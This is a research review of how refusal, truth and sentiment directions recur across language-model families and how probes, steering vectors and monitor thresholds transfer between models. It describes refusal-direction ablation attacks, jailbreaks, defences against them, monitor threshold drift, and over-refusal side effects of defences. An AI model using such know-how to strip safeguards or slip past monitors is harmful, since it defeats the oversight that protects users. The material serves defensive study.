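Hu and colleagues also found that context shifts words' activations in similar ways in different models. They recorded how the activations of about 1,000 words shifted between a neutral sentence and one about, say, feelings. To predict each held-out word's shift in a target model (a Llama, Mistral or Gemma model), they looked up which other words shifted similarly in Qwen2.5 7B, then averaged those words' shifts in the target model. The predictions were better than chance, but fell to about chance level when they shuffled the similarities.

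### Do larger models agree more?

If the convergence explanation is right, models that predict better should be more alike. Shang and colleagues report that displacement similarity rises with model size. Murphy and Brostow found that similarity rose by only 0.05 for every tenfold increase in parameters within a family, and most of the rise came below about one billion parameters. Nearly all the chat models in the refusal studies are above that size, so size probably explains little of the variation between them.

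A model's ability may matter more than its size in determining whether it shares directions with other models. Hu and colleagues compared how context shifts the representations of words in Qwen2.5 32B and in other models. Agreement with Qwen2.5 32B correlated at 0.78 with the other models' scores on a general knowledge exam and at 0.31 with their number of parameters. But only 16 of the other models had exam scores, and five of those were smaller Qwen2.5 models, which share a developer and much of their training data with the 32B model. The researchers acknowledge they can't separate ability from the quality of the training data.

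The Pythia models could help separate the effect of model size from the effect of shared training text, since every size was trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. If the larger Pythia models have directions more similar to those in other families than the smaller ones do, extra shared text can't be the reason.

Results for larger models also depend on what researchers measure. *Back into Plato's Cave* found that image and text models agree less about nearest neighbours in larger tests, and concluded that models don't converge on a shared picture of the world. Shang and colleagues didn't use neighbour-based measures, so their results don't directly contradict that finding. They also didn't test the largest models.

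### Recurrence as the normal case

The section on sentiment raised the need for a baseline count of the concepts that have a working direction in every family. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing one. The researchers chose 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, or real work toward a goal and reward hacking (getting credit without doing the task). Two language models wrote 1,000 short stories for each side of every pair, in five languages and ten genres. The researchers then computed a difference in means for every pair in the base and chat versions of Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

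The directions also worked on text that people had written. For each direction, the researchers searched samples of real conversations and web pages for the texts with the most extreme scores, then used another model to judge whether those texts expressed the concept. Every one of the 1,036 pairs had at least one confirmed example in all three families, about 99% had at least 16, and between 89% and 92% had at least 64. In steering tests, most directions pushed the chat models' answers toward the intended concept.

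The researchers chose these 1,036 pairs for their relevance to safety, so they are not a random sample of concepts. But the list also includes formality and the safe use of computer memory, which developers probably didn't focus on in safety training. The test was also easy to pass, since it required only one good example among the highest-scoring texts. Even so, it is striking that the method hardly ever failed.

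Scherbakov and colleagues also report that the vectors' geometry is shared across models. This is stronger recurrence, because it covers how concepts relate to each other as well as whether each has a direction. But all the models processed the same stories by the same two authors, and Eldagla and colleagues showed how much a direction can depend on who wrote the texts. Giving each model stories by different authors would be a stricter test.

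The cosine between two vectors also depends on how many stories were used to compute them. Two vectors for the same concept in the same model had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47 when each came from eight stories per side, though they still separated new stories quite well. With 128 stories, the cosine was above 0.9. A low cosine between directions computed from a handful of examples may therefore be mostly due to noise.

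This extends the argument from sentiment to nearly every concept researchers have tried, so the existence of a refusal or truth direction in a new model needs no separate explanation. It does not explain why the refusal direction controls refusal. The natural explanation for that is similar post-training, because every developer trains its chat models to treat harmful requests differently from harmless ones.

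### Common text or a common world?

The strongest objection to convergence is that all these language models trained on overlapping text. The families in Hu and colleagues' study trained on quite different amounts and mixtures of text, from 300 billion tokens for Pythia to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5, and DeepSeek's model trained on both English and Chinese. But much of their training data is the same public web text.

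Controls with scrambled sentences and fixed word vectors show that models share more than simple patterns of which words occur together. But models could learn the richer patterns from the same pages too, so these controls don't rule out shared training data as the explanation.

Even the theoretical case for convergence assumes common data in one sense. Murphy and Brostow cite proofs that models trained with the usual prediction loss recover the same representation up to an invertible linear map. The basic argument is short. Leaving aside normalisation, a model's log probability for token y after text x is

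log p(y | x) = u_y·h(x) − log Z(x)

where h(x) is the final activation, u_y is the token's output vector, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting the same expression for some reference token 0 removes Z(x). If a second model gives exactly the same probabilities, then for every text and token

(u_y − u₀)·h(x) = (u′_y − u′₀)·h′(x)

Now take as many tokens as the activations have entries, and make the differences u_y − u₀ the rows of a matrix U, with U′ for the second model. If both matrices are invertible,

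h′(x) = U′⁻¹U·h(x)

One fixed matrix, U′⁻¹U, then converts every activation in the first model into the corresponding activation in the second. It also converts a difference in means r into U′⁻¹U·r, so any concept with a direction in one model has one in the other.

This simple version covers only the last layer of two models of equal width. More importantly, it applies only if the two models give the same probabilities, so they must have learned to predict the same kind of text. It explains why two good predictors of English web pages would share directions, but not whether a model trained on web pages would share them with one trained on medieval chronicles.

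Models never trained on text provide better evidence against the objection. Shang and colleagues used photographs and their captions to compare Llama 3 8B with DINO, an image model trained only on pictures. The displacement score was 0.306, almost the same as the 0.311 for CLIP, an image model trained on pictures together with text. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between language models and classifiers trained only on labelled images. The language model's vector for a word such as "elephant" then raised the classifier's score for that object above almost all others, even when they had left that object out of the fit.

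A language model and an image model can't have learned this from the same pages, so some structure probably comes from the world that both kinds of data describe. But 0.31 is far below the 0.73 between language models on captions. The lower figure may reflect the difference between pictures and words, or how much of the agreement between language models depends on common text. The classifiers' labels also came from people, who chose which objects to name.

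The main limitation for safety is that the evidence that best rules out shared text as the explanation comes from photographs. It covers concepts such as elephants and dogs, which matter least for safety, because refusals and false beliefs are hard to photograph. There is even some reason to think the amount of text matters for refusal, since Ivanova found no working direction in Qwen2.5 with prompts in Bashkir or Tajik, for which training text is presumably scarce.

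Base models may also have learned about refusal from chatbots. Recently collected web text contains a lot of AI-written replies, including refusals, so a refusal direction in a recent base model doesn't necessarily come from human writing. Checking base models whose training data predate chatbots would help settle this.

### An experiment that varies one thing at a time

The experiment proposed earlier for jailbreaks, which gives two base models the same two courses of safety training, could also separate these explanations if researchers trained the base models themselves. They would train several base models on each of two text collections, A and B, starting each model from different random weights. The two courses of safety training would use different requests, refusals and authors. For each pair of finished models, the researchers would use neutral text to fit a map from one model to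 the other, transfer a refusal vector through it, and compare its effect with that of the receiving model's own vector.

The table shows the four kinds of pair, with invented scores to illustrate the calculation.

| | Same post-training | Different post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining text | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Different pretraining text | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The bottom right cell is the estimate for convergence, because those models share neither pretraining text nor post-training. It has to be compared with the score for vectors carried through a map fitted on mismatched texts. Shared pretraining text adds 0.10 (one row up), and similar post-training adds 0.25 (one column left). With these numbers, convergence would account for most of the effect and post-training for most of the rest. The same calculation for sentiment and truth would show whether refusal is unusual.

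Choosing collections A and B is the hard part. Two random halves of the same web crawl contain different pages but the same kinds of text, so agreement between models trained on them would rule out only the narrowest common-data explanation, that models learn from the same documents. A stronger test would use text from different sources, languages or periods, and remove AI-written text from at least one collection. But if the collections differ too much, a low score might mean only that one model had too little material to learn what a dangerous request is.

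An invented world like Li and colleagues' drug example avoids this problem because the experimenter controls both the facts and the wording. One pair of models could learn the same facts from texts with no sentence in common, while another pair learned different facts from sentences of the same form. If the directions matched only in the first pair, the shared facts would be responsible. Models of that size can easily be trained many times, but they may be too small to behave like ordinary chat models.

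Some of the models needed for the full design already exist. Llama's chat version and Tulu 3 SFT have the same pretraining and different post-training. For the opposite case, the experiment in the previous section gave SmolLM2 and two Llama models the same post-training, and Li and colleagues' comparison model trained on much of the same Tulu 3 data as the Llama-based Tulu. Measuring refusal directions in those models would take far less work than training new ones. It would show whether two different base models end up with more similar refusal directions when they learn to refuse from the same examples, though it wouldn't resolve the question of overlapping web text.

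## What recurrence allows safety tools to assume

Suppose a company has built a monitor that uses a truth direction in a Llama model, and now wants one for a Qwen model. How much of its work it can reuse depends on which of these assumptions it needs, listed roughly from safest to riskiest:

1. The new model has a direction for the concept.
2. The recipe that found the direction in the old model will find it in the new one.
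3. A probe carried over from the old model will detect the concept.
4. A steering vector carried over will control the behaviour.
5. The old score threshold still gives the same rate of false alarms.
6. The results extend to closed models, or to models much larger than the ones studied.

### Finding the direction again

The first assumption is fairly safe for chat models of ordinary size, since Scherbakov and colleagues' method hardly ever failed in three families. It is less safe for very small models, because *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports no activation signal for hallucination in models below 400 million parameters. In larger models, output confidence detected hallucinations better than the probes did. Steering along the probe directions corrected no hallucinations in any of seven models, so a direction can exist without being useful for control.

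A recipe consists of a formula, a layer and a token position, and these don't transfer equally well between models. Sadeghi and Becker found that in the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, probes at 44% of each model's depth had an average AUROC within 0.004 of the best layer's. Steering depended much more on the layer. In Llama, the truthfulness vector changed the log-probability gap between true and false answers by 0.46 at layer 10 but by only 0.01 at layer 28, where a probe still had an AUROC of 0.94.

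The formula used to compute a direction also matters. In Gemma, the plain difference in means had an AUROC of only 0.60 as a probe for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. Correcting for noise raised both to about 0.97. Someone who tried only the difference in means would wrongly conclude that Gemma barely represents either concept.

For some detectors, the best layers differ between models. *SALLIE* (2026) describes a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model processes. Its selection procedure chose early layers for text and late layers for images in Gemma 3, but late layers for both in SmolVLM2.

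The recipe also needs examples of the behaviour, and a well-behaved model produces few. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,560 responses from Qwen3.5 9B to choose a layer for a direction that tracks harmful actions, and only two were unsafe. This scarcity is a practical reason to transfer a direction from another model instead of computing a new one.

### Why a good detector can be a poor steering vector

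As the two-number example at the start showed, the noise correction that improves a probe can make the same vector worse for steering. Sadeghi and Becker varied the amount of correction with the formula

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹r

Here r is again the difference in means, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for the within-class variation Σ, while a very large λ makes Σ irrelevant, so w points along r. They scaled every w to length 1 and tested it both as a probe and as a steering vector. To make the steering tests comparable, they measured each vector's effect at whatever strength changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount.

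Probes worked best with λ close to the average variance within a class, where their AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98. Steering worked best with λ at least ten times larger. For truthfulness, vectors near the best probe had 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference-in-means vector.

Much of this gap follows from a simple approximation. Suppose only the part of a push that lies along r changes the behaviour. If w has cosine c with r, and the limit on side effects allows w to push k times as hard, then

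effect of w ÷ effect of r ≈ k·c

Near the best probes, c was between 0.25 and 0.46 and k between 1.3 and 1.5. With c = 0.3 and k = 1.4, the probe direction would have 42% of the effect. The approximation reproduced the shape of the measured curves in all three models, though it underestimated the effects in Gemma.

The results for sentiment are less clear. A direction between the two extremes steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference in means, but when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

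### Two rules for carrying a direction

The map from model A to model B converts a displacement in A into one in B, while the transpose of the map from B to A converts a probe on A into one on B. An example with two numbers per activation shows what happens if someone confuses the two rules.

Suppose model B is identical to model A except that it stores the first number of each activation ten times larger. An activation of (3, 2) in A is then (30, 2) in B. Adding (1, 1) in A moves it to (4, 3), which is (40, 3) in B, so the matching displacement in B is (10, 1). If we instead use (1, 1) as a probe in A, it gives (3, 2) a score of 3 + 2 = 5. To get 5 from (30, 2), the probe in B has to be (0.1, 1). If we converted the probe like a displacement, it would become (10, 1) and give a score of 302, nearly all of it from the first number.

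The same mistake damages real probes. Sadeghi and Becker measure a carried probe's performance as a percentage of the receiving model's own above-chance AUROC. In the four transfers into Gemma, probes carried by the right rule kept 86–91%, while those carried by the displacement rule kept between −10% and 17%. The displacement rule did less damage in transfers into Llama and Qwen, where probes still kept 62–87%, so someone who tested only those models might not notice the error.

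With a rotation, the two rules give the same vector. Probes transferred with a rotation did about as well as those transferred with the usual map in ten of twelve cases, and worse in the other two, both transfers of sentiment probes into Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker didn't test steering with rotated vectors.

### How much survives the transfer

The main comparison used maps fitted on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts. The table gives each carried direction's performance as a percentage of what the receiving model's own direction achieved. For steering, both directions are differences in means.

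| From → to | Truthfulness probe | Truthfulness steering | Sentiment probe | Sentiment steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81 | 64 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama → Gemma | 89 | 44 | 86 | 72 |
| Qwen → Llama | 83 | 54 | 91 | 65 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88 | 53 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma → Llama | 91 | 62 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89 | 69 | 91 | 81 |

Probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance, and steering vectors kept less than the matching probe in 11 of 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to call a direction strongly shared if it kept at least 80% and weakly shared if it kept less than 50%. Every probe met the 80% threshold, but nine of the twelve steering vectors fell between the two thresholds. The criteria left that range unclassified, so those nine results are inconclusive, though most of these vectors still had a substantial effect.

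The twelve cases are also not independent, because they involve only three models. Gemma's peculiarities alone affect eight of them.

The percentages for probes look better than they are. If a model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.95, a carried probe that keeps 85% of the above-chance part has

0.5 + 0.85 × (0.95 − 0.5) = 0.88

The original probe ranks 5% of pairs wrongly, and the carried one ranks 12% wrongly, more than twice as many. Another measure, d′, is the distance between the two classes' average scores, in units of the spread within a class. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, d′ falls from 2.33 to 1.68, so the carried probe keeps 72% of the separation. On this scale, the probes in the study kept 65–79%, and steering vectors kept less than the matching probe in nine cases instead of eleven.

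Some of the steering loss may come from the maps. They explained 48–70% of the variation in the receiving model's activations on neutral text, but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A better map might transfer steering vectors more accurately, so these figures don't establish how much the models themselves differ.

The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own difference-in-means vector, yet produced 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Most of the length of Gemma's own vector apparently lies along directions that don't encode sentiment. This supports the earlier suspicion that Gemma's geometry is unusual but its concepts are fairly ordinary, and it shows that a low cosine is a poor reason to reject a carried vector.

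A third concept, whether the model can answer a question correctly, is closer to a practical safety tool. Steering a model along its own "unknown" direction raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 18–44 percentage points on questions where its wrong answers varied, but by only 2–5 points where it kept repeating the same wrong answer. When transferred to another model, probes for this concept kept 89–96% of their performance, while steering vectors kept 30–79% of their effect on questions with varying wrong answers.

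Detection therefore seems to transfer between families better than control does. The anchor-based detectors and deception probes described earlier also worked across most pairs of families, whereas the transferred misalignment vectors failed their specificity controls.

### Carrying vectors to larger siblings

Bonás and colleagues tested steering vectors in models that can call tools, such as a program that filters job applications. A model may refuse a harmful request in words and still issue the tool call that carries it out. The researchers therefore counted a response as unsafe if it proposed a consequential call that advanced the harmful request, regardless of the accompanying text.

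They took four replies to each request and calculated z, the share that were unsafe. The direction is

d ∝ Σ(zᵢ − z̄)·xᵢ

where xᵢ is the activation for request i and z̄ is the average share. If every z were 0 or 1, this would reduce to the ordinary difference in means. They then carried the directions from Qwen3.5 9B, Ministral 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to larger models of the same families, using linear maps fitted only on benign requests. Adding a direction should raise the rate of unsafe calls, and subtracting it should lower the rate. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

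| Receiving model | Operation | Unmodified rate | Carried direction | Model's own direction | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | add | 0% | +76 | +1 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | add | 1% | +4 | +7 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | add | 4% | +28 | +77 | +47 |
| Ministral 3 14B | subtract | 19% | −8 | −3 | +7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | subtract | 48% | −35 | −30 | −18 |

The rows for subtraction, the operation a safety tool would use, look encouraging. Random vectors changed the rates by at most 1.6 points, and accuracy on ordinary tool tasks fell by less than 3 points. Running each model's own direction at a separately chosen strength distorts the comparison with the carried vector. Ministral's own direction lowered the rate by 3 points at its chosen strength, but by 11 points at the carried vector's strength. Qwen has no row for subtraction because it proposed no relevant calls in the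 tests for choosing a strength.

For Llama, Bonás and colleagues computed a direction after shuffling the labels for which requests had produced unsafe calls. This direction had half the carried vector's effect when subtracted, and a larger effect than the carried vector did when added. They tried only one shuffle per model, and it may have preserved part of the real pattern, as happened with the sycophancy direction in *SteerCheck*. Even so, the Llama result is weaker evidence of a specific effect than the comparison with random vectors suggests.

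The measured reduction in unsafe calls also depends on which model labels the responses. For Llama 70B, it was 12, 35 or 39 points across three judge models. No humans checked the labels.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) had earlier transferred a refusal vector between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*. The transferred vector had about the same effect as the receiving model's own vector, though each point on their curves averages only 15 responses. They also add the offset from the map between the models to the transferred vector, although the offset should cancel.

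Both studies look only within model families. Together with Sadeghi and Becker's results, they make a vector taken from one model a reasonable starting point for steering another. None of these results justifies using the vector without measuring its effect on the new model.

### Does the old threshold still hold?

A monitor raises an alarm when a probe's score passes a threshold. As the example of ignorance refusals showed, a probe can have a perfect AUROC and a badly placed threshold. Suppose the scores of benign prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If a new version of the model adds 1.3 to every score, harmful prompts outrank benign ones as often as before, but the threshold now flags 15% of benign prompts.

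In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probe thresholds to flag 1% of benign prompts, then updated the models without changing the probes or thresholds. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests. In the other nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006 in any of the 18 tests, so a check based on AUROC would have missed the problem.

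These were updates within one lineage, the easiest case. Shire and Kim also tried correcting for the update with a linear map, which comes closest to transferring a probe and its threshold together. A map fitted by ridge regression preserved the AUROC, but the false-alarm rate at the old threshold was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. With a rotation, it was off by that much in 13 of the 27. Ridge regression pulls its predictions toward the average, which narrows the spread of scores and may explain the difference.

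Resetting the threshold takes little work and no harmful examples. Developers run stored benign prompts through the new model and move the threshold until it flags 1% of them. In the first nine tests, this brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target on average. The result is less exact with a small sample. With 1,000 prompts, the threshold depends on only the ten highest scores, so the true rate will typically miss the target by about a third.

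The benign prompts used to set a detector's threshold also have to resemble what users send. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On prompts from real users, the rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Thresholds set on one collection of real conversations worked better on another, though not perfectly.

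A new threshold can't repair a probe that no longer ranks prompts correctly. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) moved probes from one safety benchmark to another. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the moved probes caught at most 15% of hazards even with the best possible threshold, compared with 34–89% for probes trained on the new benchmark. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) found that a new threshold partly repaired a probe that had become unreliable after Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned. The probe's average accuracy on the two classes rose from 60% to 71%, where guessing gives 50%.

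Using one threshold for every model would be riskier still. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) proposes fixed thresholds for judging whether someone has altered a model's safety training. The thresholds come from the same 14 models that the study tested, and the paper acknowledges that they may not generalise to others.

### A million prompts

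Small differences in the false-alarm rate matter because harmful prompts are rare. Take a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a monitor that catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of benign ones:

- It catches 0.90 × 1,000 = 900 harmful prompts.
- It raises 0.05 × 999,000 = 49,950 false alarms.

Only 1.8% of the alarms are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct, so results on balanced data are a poor guide to how often the alarms a reviewer sees would be correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09% for half the alarms to be correct.

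This example is also optimistic about the probe. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of harmful prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate takes an AUROC of about 0.98. At the same false-alarm rate, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 75%, and the carried probe, with an AUROC of 0.88, catches 51%.

An outdated threshold could do even more damage. In Shire and Kim's worst case, false alarms in the same million prompts would rise from about 10,000 to 151,000.

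One solution is to use the probe as a first filter. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use two thresholds. The system clears prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to a language model. When about 8% of prompts went to the language model, the combination had a lower error rate than either method alone, though the error bars were wide. In the example above, suppose a second classifier checked all 50,850 alarms and dismissed 98% of the false ones and 5% of the correct ones. That would leave 855 correct alarms and 999 false ones, which reviewers could plausibly handle.

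### Closed and much larger models

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind also provide the best evidence here that probes are useful in a closed model. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to classify the requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. These findings informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

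This supports the first two assumptions for one closed model and one kind of misuse. It does not bear on the other three, because the researchers trained the probes on Gemini's own activations. Their best designs were small networks that combine scores from many tokens, not a single direction. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, so a probe may fail when the inputs change, even within one model.

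The largest model to receive a vector from another model in these studies has 70 billion parameters. Bello and colleagues leave open how much two models can differ in size before a linear map between them fails, and whether a linear map can connect different families. Sadeghi and Becker have since shown that linear maps can connect three families, but only for models of 8 to 12 billion parameters.

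### Checks before relying on a carried tool

A developer who can run the new model and record its activations can check most of this directly:

1. **Compare with the model's own direction.** If there are enough labelled examples to compute one, it may make the carried direction unnecessary.
2. **Test the map on relevant text.** A map that fits Wikipedia well may fit conversations about the concept badly.
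3. **Test the probe on examples from a new source.** Probes carried over for other concepts should do clearly worse.
4. **Test steering against the controls listed earlier for carried vectors.** Vectors computed after several shuffles of the labels make the test stricter. More than one judge should score the results, and the model's ordinary abilities need testing too.
5. **Set a new threshold on recent benign traffic.** A separate sample should confirm the false-alarm rate. With 10,000 benign prompts, a measured rate of 1% is accurate to about 0.2 percentage points.
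6. **Measure the catch rate at that threshold.** With 100 harmful prompts, a measured rate of 90% is uncertain by about 6 points either way.
7. **Repeat the last two checks after every update.** Shire and Kim's results suggest doing so even when the AUROC has hardly changed.

The developer should also check what happens when someone acts on the alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a critic model that had an AUROC of 0.94 but could make an agent less successful once its scores triggered interventions.

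Outsiders can do almost none of this with a closed model. They can't record its activations, so they can't fit a map, compute a direction or see a probe's scores. They can send it benign and harmful prompts and count how many are blocked, but they can't tell whether a probe, another classifier or the model's own refusal was responsible. They also can't learn where the developer set a probe's threshold, how often the probe raises false alarms on real traffic, or whether anyone reset the threshold after the last update.

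Testing an open-weight model from the same developer doesn't fill this gap. Even when both models came from the same family, Bonás and colleagues needed the larger model's activations to fit the map and its responses to choose the steering strength.

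## Risks and benefits for open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run all the checks in the previous section, because they can record its activations. They can also change the model, and can often remove its refusals easily, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Because refusal takes a similar form in many model families, a discovery about one model might help people misuse or protect many others.

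### Does recurrence make misuse easier?

Anyone who holds a model's weights can compute its refusal direction directly, so an attacker doesn't need to study refusal in one open-weight model to use the result against another. Outsiders can't use a direction found in another model on a closed model, because they can't change its activations.

The measurements mostly support this reply. In Kim and Han's steering tests, Mistral's own refusal vector lowered the share of safe replies more than the borrowed one did. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison within model families in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, attacking retrained versions of several chat models with either the original model's refusal direction or the retrained version's own. The retrained version's own direction was more effective in 10 of 13 comparisons.

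In one of the three exceptions, the original model's direction was far more effective. Information from another model can therefore matter when a defence has disguised a model's own direction. But using another model's direction is much easier within a lineage than between families.

Transferring a direction between models would save more work for behaviour that a model rarely shows, such as the harmful tool calls in Bonás and colleagues' study. It could also matter if people developed jailbreaks on open-weight models and used them on closed ones, though jailbreaks can transfer without a shared direction.

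The added risk also depends on how well a model's safeguards work. If a model already helps with most harmful requests, a better way of removing its refusals adds little risk. AISI reports that safeguards barely impeded its tests of recent open-weight models. The Decoder describes a similar result from a joint evaluation by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

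### Would one weakness affect many models?

A shared structure could still create a shared weakness, so that one discovery affects many models. Suppose a new attack has a 10% chance of working on each of ten models. The table compares models that fail independently with models that all share the weakness.

| Chance that the attack works on | Independent weaknesses | One shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
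| at least one model | 65% | 10% |
| five or more models | 0.2% | 10% |

The expected number of affected models is one whether weaknesses are shared or independent. Someone who needs only one compliant model is better off when weaknesses are independent. A shared weakness does more harm to people who rely on models failing separately, such as a company that uses one model to check another's output.

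There is good evidence that a single discovery can apply to many models. Arditi and colleagues' method worked in all 13 of their chat models, and attacks on activations succeeded against the original models from all four families that Xie and colleagues tested. The method carried over between models, but each model needed its own direction.

There is also evidence that models have different weaknesses. After Xie and colleagues gave four models the same defensive training, one type of altered prompt still worked 73.5% of the time on Mistral 7B but at most 0.2% of the time on the other three.

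Common structure should also help with repairs, because the same method can protect several model families. However, developers can't recall downloaded copies, and a repair protects only the copies whose holders install it. Copies with a newly discovered weakness may therefore remain in use long after a fix exists.

### Training a model to refuse without the direction

DeepRefusal, a defence by Xie and colleagues, trains a model to refuse even when its refusal direction is suppressed. They compute the direction once, then ablate it at random layers and tokens while fine-tuning the model to refuse harmful requests. Each layer is selected with probability p, and so is each token within a selected layer. With p = 0.5, the direction is therefore ablated at a given layer and token a quarter of the time. Because the model can't rely on the direction, it has to learn other ways to refuse.

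The training also includes answers that start out harmful, which the model must learn to break off. The whole process takes about 45 minutes on one GPU.

The table gives the highest remaining attack success rate in each category, along with two measures of side effects. Needless refusals are the share of harmless prompts that the model refused. The conversation score comes from MT-bench, which rates answers out of 10.

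| Model | Altered prompts | Attacks on activations | Answers begun by the attacker | Needless refusals | Change in conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 29.0% | −0.95 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.0% | 36.9% | 0.0% | 21.5% | −0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.5% | −0.90 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 30.5% | −0.77 |

Apart from the two large failures, these results are impressive. A defence trained against one direction might fail against others, especially if refusal directions form a cone. Xie and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B with directions computed in several other ways, including two based on the cone, and no attack succeeded more than 1.3% of the time. In five languages other than English, three of them with relatively little training text, the defence reduced success rates from 4–57% to at most 6%.

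The rate of needless refusals looks high partly because the test used harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The paper gives no figures for the original models, so the increase due to DeepRefusal is unknown. Ordinary refusal training on the same data led to more needless refusals in three of the four models. General knowledge scores changed by less than one percentage point, and accuracy on school mathematics changed by −3.0 to +4.6 points.

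In Llama 3 8B, raising p made attacks on activations less successful but led the model to refuse more harmless prompts. The attacks succeeded 73.5% of the time with p = 0.3 and 3.3% with p = 0.5. One reason for the drop may be that the chance of ablation at any one place is p², which rises from 9% to 25%. With p = 1, none of these attacks succeeded, but the model refused 49.5% of the harmless prompts, up from 28.5% with p = 0.5.

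Xie and colleagues exclude fine-tuning attacks from their study, so their results don't show that refusals would survive everything someone with the weights could do.

### Restoring refusals after fine-tuning

Many people weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it on harmless material from their own field. A refusal fingerprint might reveal the change, but it doesn't repair anything. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, repair such models with the refusal direction of the chat model they came from. Their method, SPECTRA, edits the weights of one layer so that its output h becomes

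h′ = h + α(r·Πh)r

Here r is the parent's refusal direction, α sets the strength of the edit, and Π keeps only the part of h that lies in the dimensions most active on harmful prompts. Suppose r is (1, 0), Π keeps the part along (1, 1), and α is 0.5. An output of (2, 2) lies entirely along (1, 1), so the edit adds (1, 0) to it. An output of (2, −2) extends just as far along r but has no part along (1, 1), so the edit leaves it unchanged.

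The edit amplifies a signal that the layer already produces, so it would do nothing for a model that had lost the signal. In a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on medical text, about three quarters of the signal remained.

In a test on that model without Π, the parent's direction reduced the success rate of optimised prompts from 31% to 4%, while the model's own direction reduced it only to 25%. Using another model's direction can therefore help defenders, at least within a lineage. The table shows results for the full method in all five models, with attack success rates in the first two columns of results.

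| Fine-tuned model | Optimised prompts | Harmful requests in the model's field | Change in needless refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, medicine | 31% → 6% | 29% → 12% | +0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, law | 66% → 43% | 17% → 7% | −0.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, finance | 62% → 47% | 8% → 7% | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, medicine | 36% → 0% | 20% → 5% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, finance | 66% → 1% | 72% → 7% | +1.3 |

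The gains are uneven, and the Llama 2 models for law and finance remain quite vulnerable. But the optimised prompts are a demanding test, because Chhabra and colleagues optimised them afresh against the repaired models. They also attacked the models with prompts rewritten by another program and by changing how the models sample words. Most of these attacks became less successful or stayed at the same level, but the success rate of one rose from 8% to 10% in the Gemma finance model.

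The small changes in needless refusals make the method look slightly better than it is, because they were measured on 1,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, which also supplied the harmless examples for computing r. These instructions are much easier to tell from harmful requests than the harmless lookalikes in the DeepRefusal test. Π is also less selective than the paper's term "low-rank" suggests, since it keeps between half and three quarters of the dimensions in the Llama 2 models.

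On ten standard benchmarks, the largest drop was 5 percentage points, in the Gemma finance model. Scores on a test of long conversations rose and fell by up to 16 points, but all the models did poorly on that test, so these changes may be mostly noise.

### Protecting models that also read images

Chat models that read images are usually language models with an image encoder attached. Developers have far more text than images for safety training, so the language model may recognise a harmful request in words but miss the same content in a picture. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, compute a refusal direction from text alone and use it to make such a model refuse unsafe images.

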